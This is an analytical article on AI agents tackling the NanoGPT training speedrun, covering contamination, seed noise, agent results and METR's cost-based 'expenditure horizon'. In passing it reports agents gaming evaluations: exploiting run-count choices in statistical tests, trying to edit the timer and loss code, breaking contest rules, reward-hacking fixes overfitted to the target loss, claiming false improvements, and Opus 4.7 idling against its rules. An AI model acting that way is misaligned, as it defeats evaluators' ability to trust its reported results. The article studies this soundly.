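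Contributors read papers too, so it is fair for an agent to know research published before its starting record. A contributor in November 2024 could use everything published by then, while a model trained in 2026 also knows what researchers learned in the following year. If the starting record is newer than the model's training data, people have the advantage, because they can read the latest papers and an agent without internet access can't.

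How much this matters varies between records. In October 2025, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* noted that many of the recent improvements had not been published outside the contest's repository. A model is less likely to have learned those from papers, though it may still have seen the repository.

Information about a technique also doesn't guarantee that an agent can use it. Zhao and colleagues suspected that two models were doing badly on the FlexAttention record because the tool was too new to be in their training data. When they gave the models an explanation of it with examples, the average scores fell from 9 percent to 7 percent for one model and from 10 percent to 6 percent for the other. Both models were from early 2025, and the agents that METR later started from record 12 were much better at applying what they knew.

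### Training on the task

A developer might also have trained its model on the speedrun itself. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do this. OpenAI does at least use the speedrun as a test, since Prime Intellect mentions that the GPT-5.6 Sol system card includes results from the timed track. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains on the speedrun, but a company that has set up the test could also use it for training.

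Asking a model about past records would not necessarily reveal such training. A model that had practised on the speedrun thousands of times could learn which kinds of changes tend to work without being able to name any record. It would then do well on this contest but might be no better at other research.

METR gives two conflicting accounts of how training an agent on the problem would bias the results. In its criteria for choosing a problem, METR expects a trained agent to do very well at first, which would overstate the agent's ability. In its list of limitations, it says the agent's expenditure horizon would be too short, which would understate that ability. The overstatement seems more likely, because practice should help an agent make quick progress. METR suggests measuring agents on several different hard problems, since a developer is less likely to have trained on all of them.

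### Separating improvements from luck

Runs of the same code have different losses largely because the starting parameters and other random choices depend on a number called the seed. An agent that tries hundreds of small changes will see many apparent improvements that are due to chance.

Prime Intellect therefore requires eight runs on fixed seeds that the agent can't change, and the average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. It estimates that code whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts. The standard deviation between single runs, σ, follows from these figures, because a result this lucky lies about 3.09 standard errors below the average:

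3.09 × σ / √8 = 3.28 − 3.27859, so σ ≈ 0.0013

The Yale team in *modded nanoGPT WR* worked with a similar noise level, about 0.0014, and treated any smaller effect as undetectable in its eight-run tests.

With this much noise, an agent that tries 100 useless changes once each can expect the best result to be about 0.0033 below the true average. That is more than twice the margin required of an eight-run average. Someone who looked only at the best single run would mistake noise for a clear improvement.

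The stricter threshold of p < 0.001 matters because agents can make many claims. If an agent submitted 100 independent versions whose true average was 3.28, the chance that at least one passed the speedrun's own rule of p < 0.01 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Under the stricter threshold, the chance would be about 10 percent.

Fixing the number of runs also stops an agent from adding runs until the average looks good, which would eventually let it pass with code that is no better than before. In earlier experiments by Prime Intellect, some models exploited the freedom to choose how many runs went into the statistical test.

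Even with fixed seeds, an agent can keep trying variations until one happens to suit those eight seeds. A final check with new runs guards against this. After its experiments, METR did at least 40 new runs of each solution with claimed progress, and the apparent gains of two older models disappeared. If the noise is similar on the timed track, 40 runs reduce the uncertainty in the average loss to about 0.0002, less than half the uncertainty with eight runs.

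Some agents manage the noise well. In about 100 of Prime Intellect's runs, 62 agents measured the noise themselves instead of trusting the figure in their instructions, which was slightly too high. Of these, 42 also found that repeating a run with the same seed changes the loss only a little. They could then compare two versions on the same seed and detect differences that would otherwise have taken many more runs to find.

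Agents still accept many false improvements during a run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of eight speedrun runs with 310 experiments. Only 16 percent of the experiments that agents described as improvements had beaten the run's best result so far. The agents built on 91 percent of these supposed improvements, and 60 percent of all follow-up experiments started from a false one.

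Part of the gap may come from the definition, since an agent can reasonably say a change improved on the version it was testing against without claiming a new best. These errors don't raise the final score if the evaluator reruns the solution, but they waste much of the agent's budget. An agent that handles noise badly will therefore make less real progress for the same money.

Requiring a minimum improvement can keep out tiny, doubtful gains. *record submissions*, the rules of another contest to train language models, requires an improvement equivalent to at least 0.005 in loss, as well as p < 0.01. But such a rule also rejects small improvements that are real. Several of the speedrun records METR studied cut training time by around 1 percent or less, so a similar minimum there could have excluded much of the history that evaluators want to use.

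### Timing both programs on the same machine

Results on the timed track include a time as well as a loss, and both are noisy. Contributors account for differences between machines by timing the old and new code on the same machine. In one case described by METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the contributor's machine. The new version took 86.22 seconds there, a saving of 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 86.10 − 0.52 = 85.58 seconds. Comparing 86.22 directly with 86.10 would have made a real improvement look like a slowdown.

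New timing rules can distort a comparison just as much. According to *modded-nanogpt*, record 21's time rose by almost 4 seconds when the organisers retimed it in February 2025, which is more than many later records saved. Zhao and colleagues avoided such errors by rerunning all the human records on the machines they used for the agents.

None of these checks help if the agent can change the timer or the test itself, so the evaluator has to keep the timer, validation data and loss calculation in code the agent can't edit. This sometimes limits what the agent can improve. Jin and colleagues replace any loss function the agent writes with their own, which prevents cheating but also rules out real gains from a better loss function.

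## How much of the human progress have agents recovered?

In controlled tests on the speedrun, agents have recovered from less than 10 percent to 81.7 percent of human progress. The tests with the lowest and highest scores were published about three months apart, but they differed in almost every respect, so the gap between the scores doesn't show how much agents improved in that time.

### Repeating known records

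The earliest large test was the June 2025 benchmark in which agents tried to match the next record in the speedrun's history. Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. They ran each model with five search methods and six combinations of hints, three times on each of the 19 tasks, for a total of 6,840 runs. The average run took about 10 hours.

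Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the human speedup on average. This condition is the closest of the six to what the contributors faced, because nobody told them what the next improvement would be.

The simplest search method had the agent write 20 separate modifications of the starting script, then kept the fastest. The other methods let the agent build on its best version so far, and some also had it repair versions that had crashed. The simple method generally did as well or better, so these agents gained little from iterating. Agents had become much better at building on their own work by August 2026, when the best one made half of its progress after the first day.

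### Records credited to AI systems

Other teams used AI to try to beat the current record. Jin and colleagues beat the August 2025 record by 2.5 seconds with a system based on o3. The system wrote ten new programs in each of 90 rounds. After the first 20 rounds, the model had to describe an idea in words before writing any code. More programs then failed, but the ones that worked were faster.

The main change in the best program was to store the model's large weight matrices in a 16-bit number format instead of a 32-bit one. This is a common way to save time, and Brunborg's list includes a similar change in a later record that cut the time by 0.8 percent. Jin and colleagues also report more unusual ideas, such as a design from Gemini 2.5 Pro that would estimate how hard each token is and spend more computation on the hard ones, but the fastest program did not come from that design.

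In shorter experiments of 50 rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.3 seconds, GPT-5 reached 174.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 174.8. All three beat the record of 175.2 seconds, but the gains by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are so small that differences in timing might explain them.

All four AI-credited records that METR counted came from specialised systems built for machine-learning research, not from general programming agents such as Claude Code. The table combines METR's descriptions with the times in Brunborg's list.

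| Record | System | Main change | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster coordination between processors, and better control of connections that skip layers | 1.2% |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one low-level routine | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient memory access in a low-level routine | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter passages early in training | 1.3% |

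Together, these four records cut the training time by about 3.8 percent. At METR's estimate of 16 hours per 1 percent, people would have needed about 60 hours to do the same. But each record is also credited to a person, and the teams did not disclose how much they guided the systems, how many attempts failed or how much computing they used. The records show that AI systems could improve heavily optimised code, but we can't tell how much of the work they did alone.

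METR classed all four ideas in the AI-credited records as imported or adapted. A third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so the chance that four picked at random would include none is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 percent. The lack of inventions among these four is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are less inventive than people.

In June 2026, the company Recursive announced the 77.34-second result that Wang (2026) reported. CLS (2026) reports in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that the same system also achieved the best results on two other kinds of benchmark without being adapted to each task. If so, Recursive's result is better evidence of general research ability than one from a system built only for the speedrun. However, Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 seconds to 76.26, with no entry at 77.34, and does not name the contributors,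 so it doesn't show whether the organisers accepted a version of Recursive's code.

General programming agents also took part. *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the optimizer track. It needed only one or two machines with A40s, which are older, slower Nvidia processors. The system had previously improved a 32-year-old bound in Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics.

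### Less than a tenth of five months' progress

These announcements don't show how agents compare with people over a longer period, because teams rarely announce their failures. In May 2026, Intology, the company behind Locus, published results from *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test that makes this comparison. Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch (a system for automated experiments) recovered 9.3 percent of the progress people made in five months.

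For example, if people had cut the time from 120 seconds to 90 over those months, 9.3 percent of that reduction would be 2.8 seconds. The agents used most of their computing for hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered changes to the training method more often than Codex did, but usually avoided implementing them.

Intology has a commercial interest in this result. When Intology (2025) launched Locus, it called the system the first to outperform human experts at AI research and development. None of the three agents tested was Intology's own, and a low score for them makes a specialised system look more valuable. The score is still plausible, since one of the models Prime Intellect tested in August had a similar result on a different track.

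### Two weeks on the optimizer track

Agents looked much better in Prime Intellect's May experiment. For two weeks, the company ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the optimizer track. The agents could use the internet and any idle processors on the company's cluster. According to Prime Intellect, the agents' roughly 10,000 training runs took about 14,000 hours of processor time on H200s, a newer version of the H100.

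The standard version of the Muon optimizer needed 3,500 steps. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the best public result when the agents started was 3,225. Their best results in each session were:

| Session | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First, working separately | 3,100 steps | 3,296 steps |
| First, after exchanging notes | not listed | 3,205 steps |
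| Only ideas that passed a novelty check | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second full session | 3,040 steps | 3,037 steps |
| Third full session | 2,930 steps | 2,950 steps |

The human record had fallen to 2,990 steps before the third session. Both agents beat it in that session, Opus 4.7 by 60 steps, or 2 percent. In a sense, they recovered more than all the human progress up to that date, although they had not worked alone from the starting code.

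Opus 4.7's final method relied on Contra-Muon, a human contributor's optimizer. Opus 4.7 found it after it had stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it, when it downloaded the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run, so Opus 4.7 might have missed Contra-Muon without the restart.

Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times. Most of these were checks on what an agent was doing, which a monitoring agent later took over. The staff also stepped in when agents broke the contest's rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. Early on, the agents treated 3,500 steps as the target, and the staff made a large difference by telling them to keep improving on each new record.

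The two agents needed different kinds of help. Opus 4.7 often declared the search finished and waited for instructions, even though its rules required it to continue. As a result, it was idle for about 22 hours of the first session. GPT-5.5 rarely stopped, but it could spend hours making small adjustments to the same few settings.

Prime Intellect considers its results a lower bound on what agents could do, because the experiment was informal and the setup had obvious flaws. That is a reasonable reading for the whole system, which included human help and access to new ideas. The results are much weaker evidence of what either model could have done alone.

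### Without the internet

In July, METR measured the cost of agents' progress in six runs on the timed track. The next large experiment, in August, was again on the optimizer track. Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. Each agent had a machine with eight H200s, the training script and a baseline of 3,290 steps. Each was told that a better method existed, but not what it was. At first, another AI model checked every run for cheating each hour. After hundreds of reports with no cases of cheating, Prime Intellect stopped these checks and reviewed the results itself.

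Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best result, including those below. The last column, also from that list, shows how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human claim of 2,600 steps each model had closed after 24 hours.

| Model | Best result | Days | Gap closed | Gap closed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 8.7 | 81.7% | 40.6% |
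| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 steps | 2.9 | 53.6% | 35.5% |
| Kimi K3 in Prime Agent | 2,930 steps | 3.6 | 52.2% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 steps | 3.0 | 39.4% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 steps | 6.1 | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,105 steps | 2.0 | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 steps | 1.1 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Fable 5 had the best result by 194 steps, although some reposts wrongly put Opus 5 first. Fable 5's best run also lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. After 24 hours, it was only 35 steps ahead, which is less than the usual difference between two runs of the same model, so the early lead may be due to chance. Fable 5's later progress is more impressive, because it removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week. Opus 5's run ended after 2.9 days, and nobody knows how far it would have gone in nine.

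The harness made little difference. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's own harness, Prime Agent, and 2,974 in Kimi's. The 44-step gap is within the usual variation between two runs, so it is poor evidence that Prime Agent is better.

The organisers had not yet accepted the human reference of 2,600 steps, and it isn't clear that people produced it without AI. By June, contributors were using Claude Code and Codex on this track, and Prime Intellect had already published the code and logs from its May experiment, so even someone working without an agent could have built on those results. The 81.7 percent therefore compares Fable 5 with the best public claim at the time, which may not be purely human progress.

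AI companies also run such tests before releasing models, but under different conditions. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the timed track with one H100 for less than a day. Anthropic's automated research test has agents improve a model that trains on ordinary processors. With so much less computing power, agents can try fewer ideas, and changes that help on eight H100s may not help on other hardware, so these companies' scores can't be ranked alongside Prime Intellect's.

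### Why 9.3 percent and 81.7 percent don't form a trend

The scores from *NanoGPT-Bench* and Prime Intellect's August experiment look like two measurements of the same thing. Both are percentages of human progress, and in both tests the agents had no internet access. But they differ in most other ways:

| | *NanoGPT-Bench* | Prime Intellect, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Training time | Number of training steps |
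| Human reference | Five months of records | A tuned baseline to the best public claim |
| Time per agent | About 2.7 days | 8.7 days for the top result |
| Agents | Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch | 18 models in several harnesses |
| Reported score | The tested agents' overall result | The best run of the best model |

The choice of track may matter most. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026), lead author of Prime Intellect's August report, describes the optimizer track as closer to research. However, that track's rules also exclude most of the changes people make on the timed track. Agents in *NanoGPT-Bench* spent most of their effort tuning settings, which would be less of a handicap on the optimizer track.

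The effects of time and selection are easier to estimate. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 40.6 percent of the gap, about half its final score. That figure comes from the best of three runs, which was then continued. If selecting the best run gave the expected advantage of about 40 steps, an average one-day run would have closed about 35 percent. No similar correction can account for the different tracks and human references.

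GPT-5.5's results show how much the conditions matter. In Codex, it reached 2,950 steps in May and 3,234 in August, which would close 49 percent and 8 percent of the gap on the August scale. The model was the same, but in May it had two weeks, public submissions, Opus 4.7's notes and help from Prime Intellect's staff, while in August it had 1.1 days and none of that help. The 41-point difference is nearly as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in August.

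Comparing older and newer models within the August experiment gives better evidence of progress. The three pairs below used the same harness and effort setting, and all the results are from the 24-hour mark.

| Older model | Gap closed | Newer model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | Claude Opus 5 | 35.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 7.2% | Kimi K3 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% |

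In each pair, the newer model closed more than twice as much of the gap. The differences are 135, 105 and 74 steps. All three exceed the typical difference of 54 steps between two runs of the same model, though the last does not exceed it by much. Newer models did not always do better, since GLM 5.2 closed 20.3 percent of the gap and GLM 5.3 never produced a valid improvement. But the three pairs suggest real progress from one generation to the next, which can't be inferred from 9.3 and 81.7 percent.

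The timed track has since changed so much that old scores on it would look very different today. For example, Brunborg's list later shows a record of 67.56 seconds. Measured against that record, Recursive's system recovered 19 percent of the progress people made from the same starting point of 79.7 seconds. Measured against Brunborg's 6.7-second record from October, the same result amounts to only 3 percent.

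### What the strongest agents do differently

Almost all the models in the August experiment found similar ideas, according to Prime Intellect, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 were better at finding out which ones worked. They led whether the researchers gave every model the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens, so they did not win just by trying more things.

Weaker models often gave up on an entire group of methods after one bad run. They also took crashes caused by their own mistakes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5, from xAI, twice dropped a useful way of normalising the optimizer's updates because of errors in its own code. Weaker models also discarded gains too small to set a record alone, even though several together could have set one.

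The stronger models tested borderline ideas with three different seeds and did the full eight runs only when their noise estimates suggested it was worthwhile. They also retested ideas after changing the rest of the method. Opus 5 retried the setting that controls how long the size of past updates affects the optimizer, and this time it produced a new record. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that each made the result worse alone but helped together. One of its late retests removed 31 steps.

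Agents also improved their results by removing parts of their methods. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its method that had produced its previous record, because a new way of normalising updates had made them useless. In May, by contrast, the agents tended to keep adding parts, and only about 5 percent of their runs tested what they could remove. One thorough round of removals improved Opus 4.7's result by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

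In the May experiment, the agents also appear to have rejected a useful idea too early. When they tried a new optimizer, they often adjusted its special settings but kept the old one's learning rate. In the first session, they dropped SOAP, a method that tracks how the parameters' updates relate to one another, and Prime Intellect suspected they had not tested it fairly. In the third session, both agents' best results used SOAP in parts of the model.

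Some agents ran small simulations before spending processor time on full training. Muon includes a calculation that makes an update about equally strong in every direction, but its standard settings do this only roughly. Using a simplified version of the problem, Kimi K3 found settings that reduced the error from as much as 32 percent to less than 0.1 percent in precise arithmetic. But a full training run, which took little compute, showed that the new settings raised the loss by 0.002, so Kimi K3 dropped them. The settings had made the calculation more exact, as the simulation predicted, but this did not improve training.

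### Do agents invent or recombine?

None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method. The best results combined techniques similar to ones in the research literature. In May, the agents made no progress when they had to use new ideas. *NanoGPT-Bench* found little algorithmic research, and METR found no inventions among the four AI-credited records. Jin and colleagues' system got its record mainly from a familiar change of number format, though they describe some of its ideas as novel. On the evidence so far, agents improve training code mostly by tuning and combining existing ideas.

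It is less clear why. Agents may have copied public submissions because copying was easier than inventing. Prime Intellect suspected this after its May experiment, and in a few trial runs it found that models were slightly more creative when they couldn't search for papers. It removed internet access in August. Without it, agents still produced no fundamentally new method, so access to other people's work was not the whole reason.

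Another explanation is that agents can propose new ideas but can't make them work. In the May session with the novelty check, Prime Intellect judged the range of ideas to be good, but none of them beat the baseline. A new optimizer has to compete with a version of Muon that people have tuned for months, so an agent that doesn't retune the learning rate for its new method may reject a good invention. Better experimental habits might therefore produce more successful inventions from the same ideas.

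The contest may also discourage invention. Prime Intellect told the agents to reach the target in as few steps as possible, and combining known methods takes less effort and is less risky than inventing new ones. Most of the human speedup that METR measured also came from imported and adapted ideas, so an agent that only recombines ideas could still recover most of the human progress.

Nobody has applied the same novelty check to human contributors' records. Most of them might fail it too, because even Contra-Muon, the human idea that helped Opus 4.7 in May, is a modification of an existing optimizer. Prime Intellect acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the lack of new methods came from the speedrun or from a limit on the models' ability. Applying the same check to human and agent submissions from the same weeks would help separate the two explanations.

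Recombination can also produce very large gains. Record 62 stored information about pairs of tokens in a table, combining a 2017 technique with ideas from DeepSeek. The 39.9-second record of autumn 2026 used a table with 84.6 million rows for short sequences of tokens. Such tables are far older than modern language models, but Brunborg set the 6.7-second record by finding a way to build a much larger one quickly. The optimizer track, where agents have their highest scores, does not allow this kind of change.

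## At what budget do people become the better buy?

A score such as 81.7 percent of human progress doesn't include what the agent's progress cost. The agents in Prime Intellect's August experiment ran for days on eight costly processors, and a company could have spent the same money on people. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent would achieve the same improvement as human workers. The agent gets further than people on smaller budgets but falls behind them on larger ones.

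### Where the curves cross

To find the horizon, an evaluator needs the agent's best validated result at each level of spending and the human effort curve for the same problem. For the speedrun, METR draws the human curve as a straight line, using its estimate of $2,500 per 1 percent improvement. The table compares that line with the results of a made-up agent whose progress slows as it spends more.

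| Budget | Agent's improvement | Human improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| $1,000 | 1.00% | 0.40% |
| $2,000 | 1.50% | 0.80% |
| $4,000 | 1.88% | 1.60% |
| $5,000 | 1.94% | 2.00% |

The curves cross at about $4,800, which is this agent's expenditure horizon. In a survey of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) gives a formal definition:

expenditure horizon = sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

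Here s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and people reach after spending x dollars. The supremum, sup, is in practice the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people. If the curves cross several times, for example because an agent finds nothing for a while and then makes a large improvement, only the last crossing counts.

### How it differs from a time horizon

METR's time horizon is based on passes and failures, so an agent that improves a program by 1.4 percent when the pass mark is 1.5 percent gets the same score as one that achieves nothing. The expenditure horizon uses the size of the improvement, so an evaluator needs fewer runs to detect a difference between two models.

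The time horizon also doesn't fix how much an agent may spend. This makes little difference if the agent stops improving long before its spending approaches a person's wages. It matters much more if the agent keeps improving after spending thousands of dollars, because its score then depends on when the evaluator stops it.

The expenditure horizon also includes the cost of experiments. In AI research, testing an idea can cost more than thinking of it, and an agent that needs 500 training runs to find an improvement is less useful than one that needs 20. A measure based only on human working time would leave out these costs.

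An evaluator can convert the dollars back into hours by dividing by a wage, but METR finds the result awkward when much of the money went on processors. The hours then measure how much labour the same budget would buy. They don't measure how long the agent worked, or mean that it has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of that length.

### Low apples and high apples

The expenditure horizon assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this might happen by adding an agent to their apple-picking model. People can reach every apple, or possible improvement, but the agent can reach only the low ones, though it may pick those faster and more cheaply:

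apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

The agent in the table follows this equation. It can reach only the low apples, which are 2 percent of the total, and every $1,000 it spends halves the number left. After $1,000 it has picked 1 percent of all the apples, and after $2,000 it has picked 1.5 percent.

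One of the three predictions METR draws from the model is that agents will do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Expert and agent scores in *RE-Bench* crossed in this way in 2024.

The model also predicts that earlier human work won't change how an agent compares with people. In the model, people pick high and low apples at the same rate, so the mix on the tree stays the same. If they first pick half of all the apples, the agent can still reach 2 percent of the rest.

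The remaining prediction is that earlier work by agents does change the comparison. Once the agent in the example has spent $4,800, only about 0.07 percent of the apples are still within its reach, so a second run could pick no more than that. Another $4,800 of human work would bring a further improvement of about 1.9 percent. A company therefore can't double an agent's gain by running it twice, even if the first run was much cheaper than a person.

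The prediction about human work is the easiest to doubt. People may also make the easiest improvements first, as the speedrun's contributors largely did when they imported known techniques in 2024. Human work would then leave fewer improvements for an agent, so the agent's horizon would be shorter on a heavily optimised record. METR could have tested this by comparing runs from an old record with runs from a recent one, but its agents' knowledge of later solutions spoiled the runs from record 12.

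Cunningham and Shetty also acknowledge that people can direct their search towards promising areas, while the model has them find apples at random. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and any help AI gives people. It is best read as an explanation of why an agent's early success may not continue.

### When there is no crossing

If an agent never gets ahead of people, its horizon is zero. If it is ahead at every budget, the curves don't cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR expects the measure to stop working for this reason as agents improve. An evaluator could then report how many dollars the agent spends per 1 percent improvement, or divide the human cost of a given result by the agent's cost. If people would need $10,000 to reach a result that an agent reaches for $2,000, the agent is five times as cost-effective, even if the curves never cross.

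The horizon is also unreliable when the curves are close together and have similar slopes, because a small error in either curve can move the crossing by thousands of dollars.

### The point at which to stop paying the agent

A company that spends exactly the expenditure horizon on an agent saves nothing, because people would have made the same progress for the same money. To save as much as possible, it should switch to people earlier, when another dollar spent on the agent starts to bring less than another dollar spent on people. Cunningham and Shetty calculate this point as:

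switching point = (1/r_A) × ln[λ × (r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) × r_H)]

For the agent in the table, people become the better buy at a budget of about $1,800. By then, the agent has made an improvement of about 1.4 percent, which would have cost about $3,600 in human labour. The difference, which METR calls the cost saving, is about $1,800, well below the $4,800 horizon.

Suppose the company has $10,000 to spend. The agent alone would improve the program by 2 percent and people alone by 4 percent. If the company spends $1,800 on the agent and the rest on people, the total improvement is about 4.7 percent, ignoring compounding. This assumes, as the model does, that people make progress at the same proportional rate after the agent has made the easy improvements.

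People become the better buy at the expenditure horizon if a company must choose between them and an agent for a whole project, but at the earlier switching point if it can use both. METR considers the cost saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to describe and to estimate from noisy data.

### Six runs from record 78

METR tested the method on six models, running each once. The agents started from record 78 of the speedrun, officially 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and processors. Each could run experiments in parallel on four machines with eight H100s. In earlier trials with a single machine, agents spent more time waiting for results, and their experiments seemed slightly less ambitious.

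METR instructed agents to test new ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight. Because agents often declare themselves finished early, the harness kept prompting them to continue. METR also stopped them from editing the timer and the loss calculation, and checked that each model was untrained when the timer started. It added these protections after agents tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

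METR's reruns also covered the three best intermediate solutions from every $500 of spending. In these reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 percent faster. At $2,500 per 1 percent, the expenditure horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. The other two models, including GPT-5.2, also had positive horizons, the lower of which was $600.

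At METR's wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, and $2,300 pays for about 15. In the spring, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could do the equivalent of about a week of professional work on such problems, though they put it at about a month elsewhere in the same article. The best agent in METR's test did the equivalent of about half a week. Its $3,300 horizon is 1.3 percent of METR's $250,000 estimate for the cost of human labour in the whole contest.

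The ranking of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is uncertain because METR ran each model only once. Prime Intellect found large differences between runs of the same model on the optimizer track. If runs vary as much on the timed track, a second pair of runs could put GPT-5.5 ahead.

### Which changes were worth merging?

A faster time doesn't always mean better code, so METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes from the two best agents the project would accept. The table shows the changes with the largest estimated gains.

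| Agent | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Fewer training steps, with a larger share on long passages | 0.6–0.8% | Mergeable, good |
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter reach for some attention layers late in training | About 0.6% | Mergeable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training beyond the planned end until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights over time | 0.5% | Mergeable, good |
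| GPT-5.5 | Freezing part of the model when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training data | 0.4% | Mergeable, good |

METR's full list has ten changes, and the maintainer would merge seven, three of them without reservations. The listed gains come from scores during the runs and add up to more than METR found on re-validation. For GPT-5.5, they total about 1.6 percent, while METR confirmed a gain of about 1 percent.

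The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster data loading the "coolest one" of the batch. GPT-5.5 found it by checking its logs to see how long each training step took. It is a general engineering improvement of the kind people often contribute. The maintainer described most of the other work as "fiddling with knobs", which might help this program but would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 versions of its solution, and most of them tried different combinations of the same few settings.

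The rejected changes that produced measurable gains were fitted too closely to the exact target loss. METR considers them a form of reward hacking, or getting a higher score without doing what the task was meant to encourage. The distinction is a matter of degree. The maintainer thought that freezing parts of a model late in training was reasonable, but not in the form GPT-5.5 used. METR also suspects that the standard for merging has fallen over the past year as large improvements have become rarer, so some recent human records might look like fiddling too.

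The maintainer estimated that the mergeable changes accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. Those changes alone gave speedups of about 0.9 percent and 0.5 percent, which people could have achieved for $2,250 and $1,250. METR's published horizons are based on the full speedups, so for someone who wants code that a project will accept, they are too long by about a third for Opus 4.8 and nearly half for GPT-5.5.

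### Changing the price of human work

The horizons also depend on the estimate that a 1 percent improvement by people costs $2,500, which is very uncertain. METR recalculated them with a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost per 1 percent gives the agent's percentage improvement at the crossing.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Improvement | GPT-5.5 horizon | Improvement |
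|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If human work costs $1,000 per 1 percent, Opus 4.8's horizon is equivalent to 48 minutes of that work. At $10,000 per 1 percent, the horizon would be more than two weeks. This tenfold increase in human cost makes the horizon 120 times as long.

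METR describes its method as "fairly robust" to errors in the human cost. It expects such errors to leave the ratios between the models' horizons roughly unchanged, and to change the improvement at the crossing much less than the dollar amount.

When the budget rises from $2,500 to $10,000, both expectations hold, as each model's horizon becomes about four times as long and the improvements hardly change. Neither expectation holds when the budget rises from $1,000 to $2,500. Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 27.5 times as long and GPT-5.5's about 14 times, while Opus 4.8's improvement at the crossing increases elevenfold.

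The models' order also changes, with GPT-5.5 ahead at the lowest cost. This is weak evidence against METR's ranking, because their improvements there differ by only about 0.03 seconds of training time, which timing noise could easily reverse. The size of the jump is a more serious problem, because between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars of spending, each 1 percent improvement with Opus 4.8 cost somewhere between $1,000 and $2,500. Whether it was cheaper than people therefore depends on where in that range the true human cost lies.

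METR's interval for the human cost, 11 to 26 hours per 1 percent, corresponds to about $1,650 to $3,900. At $3,900, the table implies a horizon of $5,100 to $5,600 for Opus 4.8. At $1,650, it shows only that the horizon would be between $120 and about $2,200. The measure is therefore fairly stable if METR has underestimated the human cost, but much less stable if METR has overestimated it. The work that METR left out, such as unsuccessful contributors' attempts, makes an underestimate more likely.

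### A crossing beyond the end of the run

Opus 4.8's horizon of $14,400 is larger than its run's budget of about $10,000. METR doesn't explain how it got the $14,400 figure, but it fits the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made no further progress after the run. At $10,000 per 1 percent, people would need $14,400 to achieve a 1.44 percent improvement, which is close to Opus 4.8's final result of about 1.5 percent.

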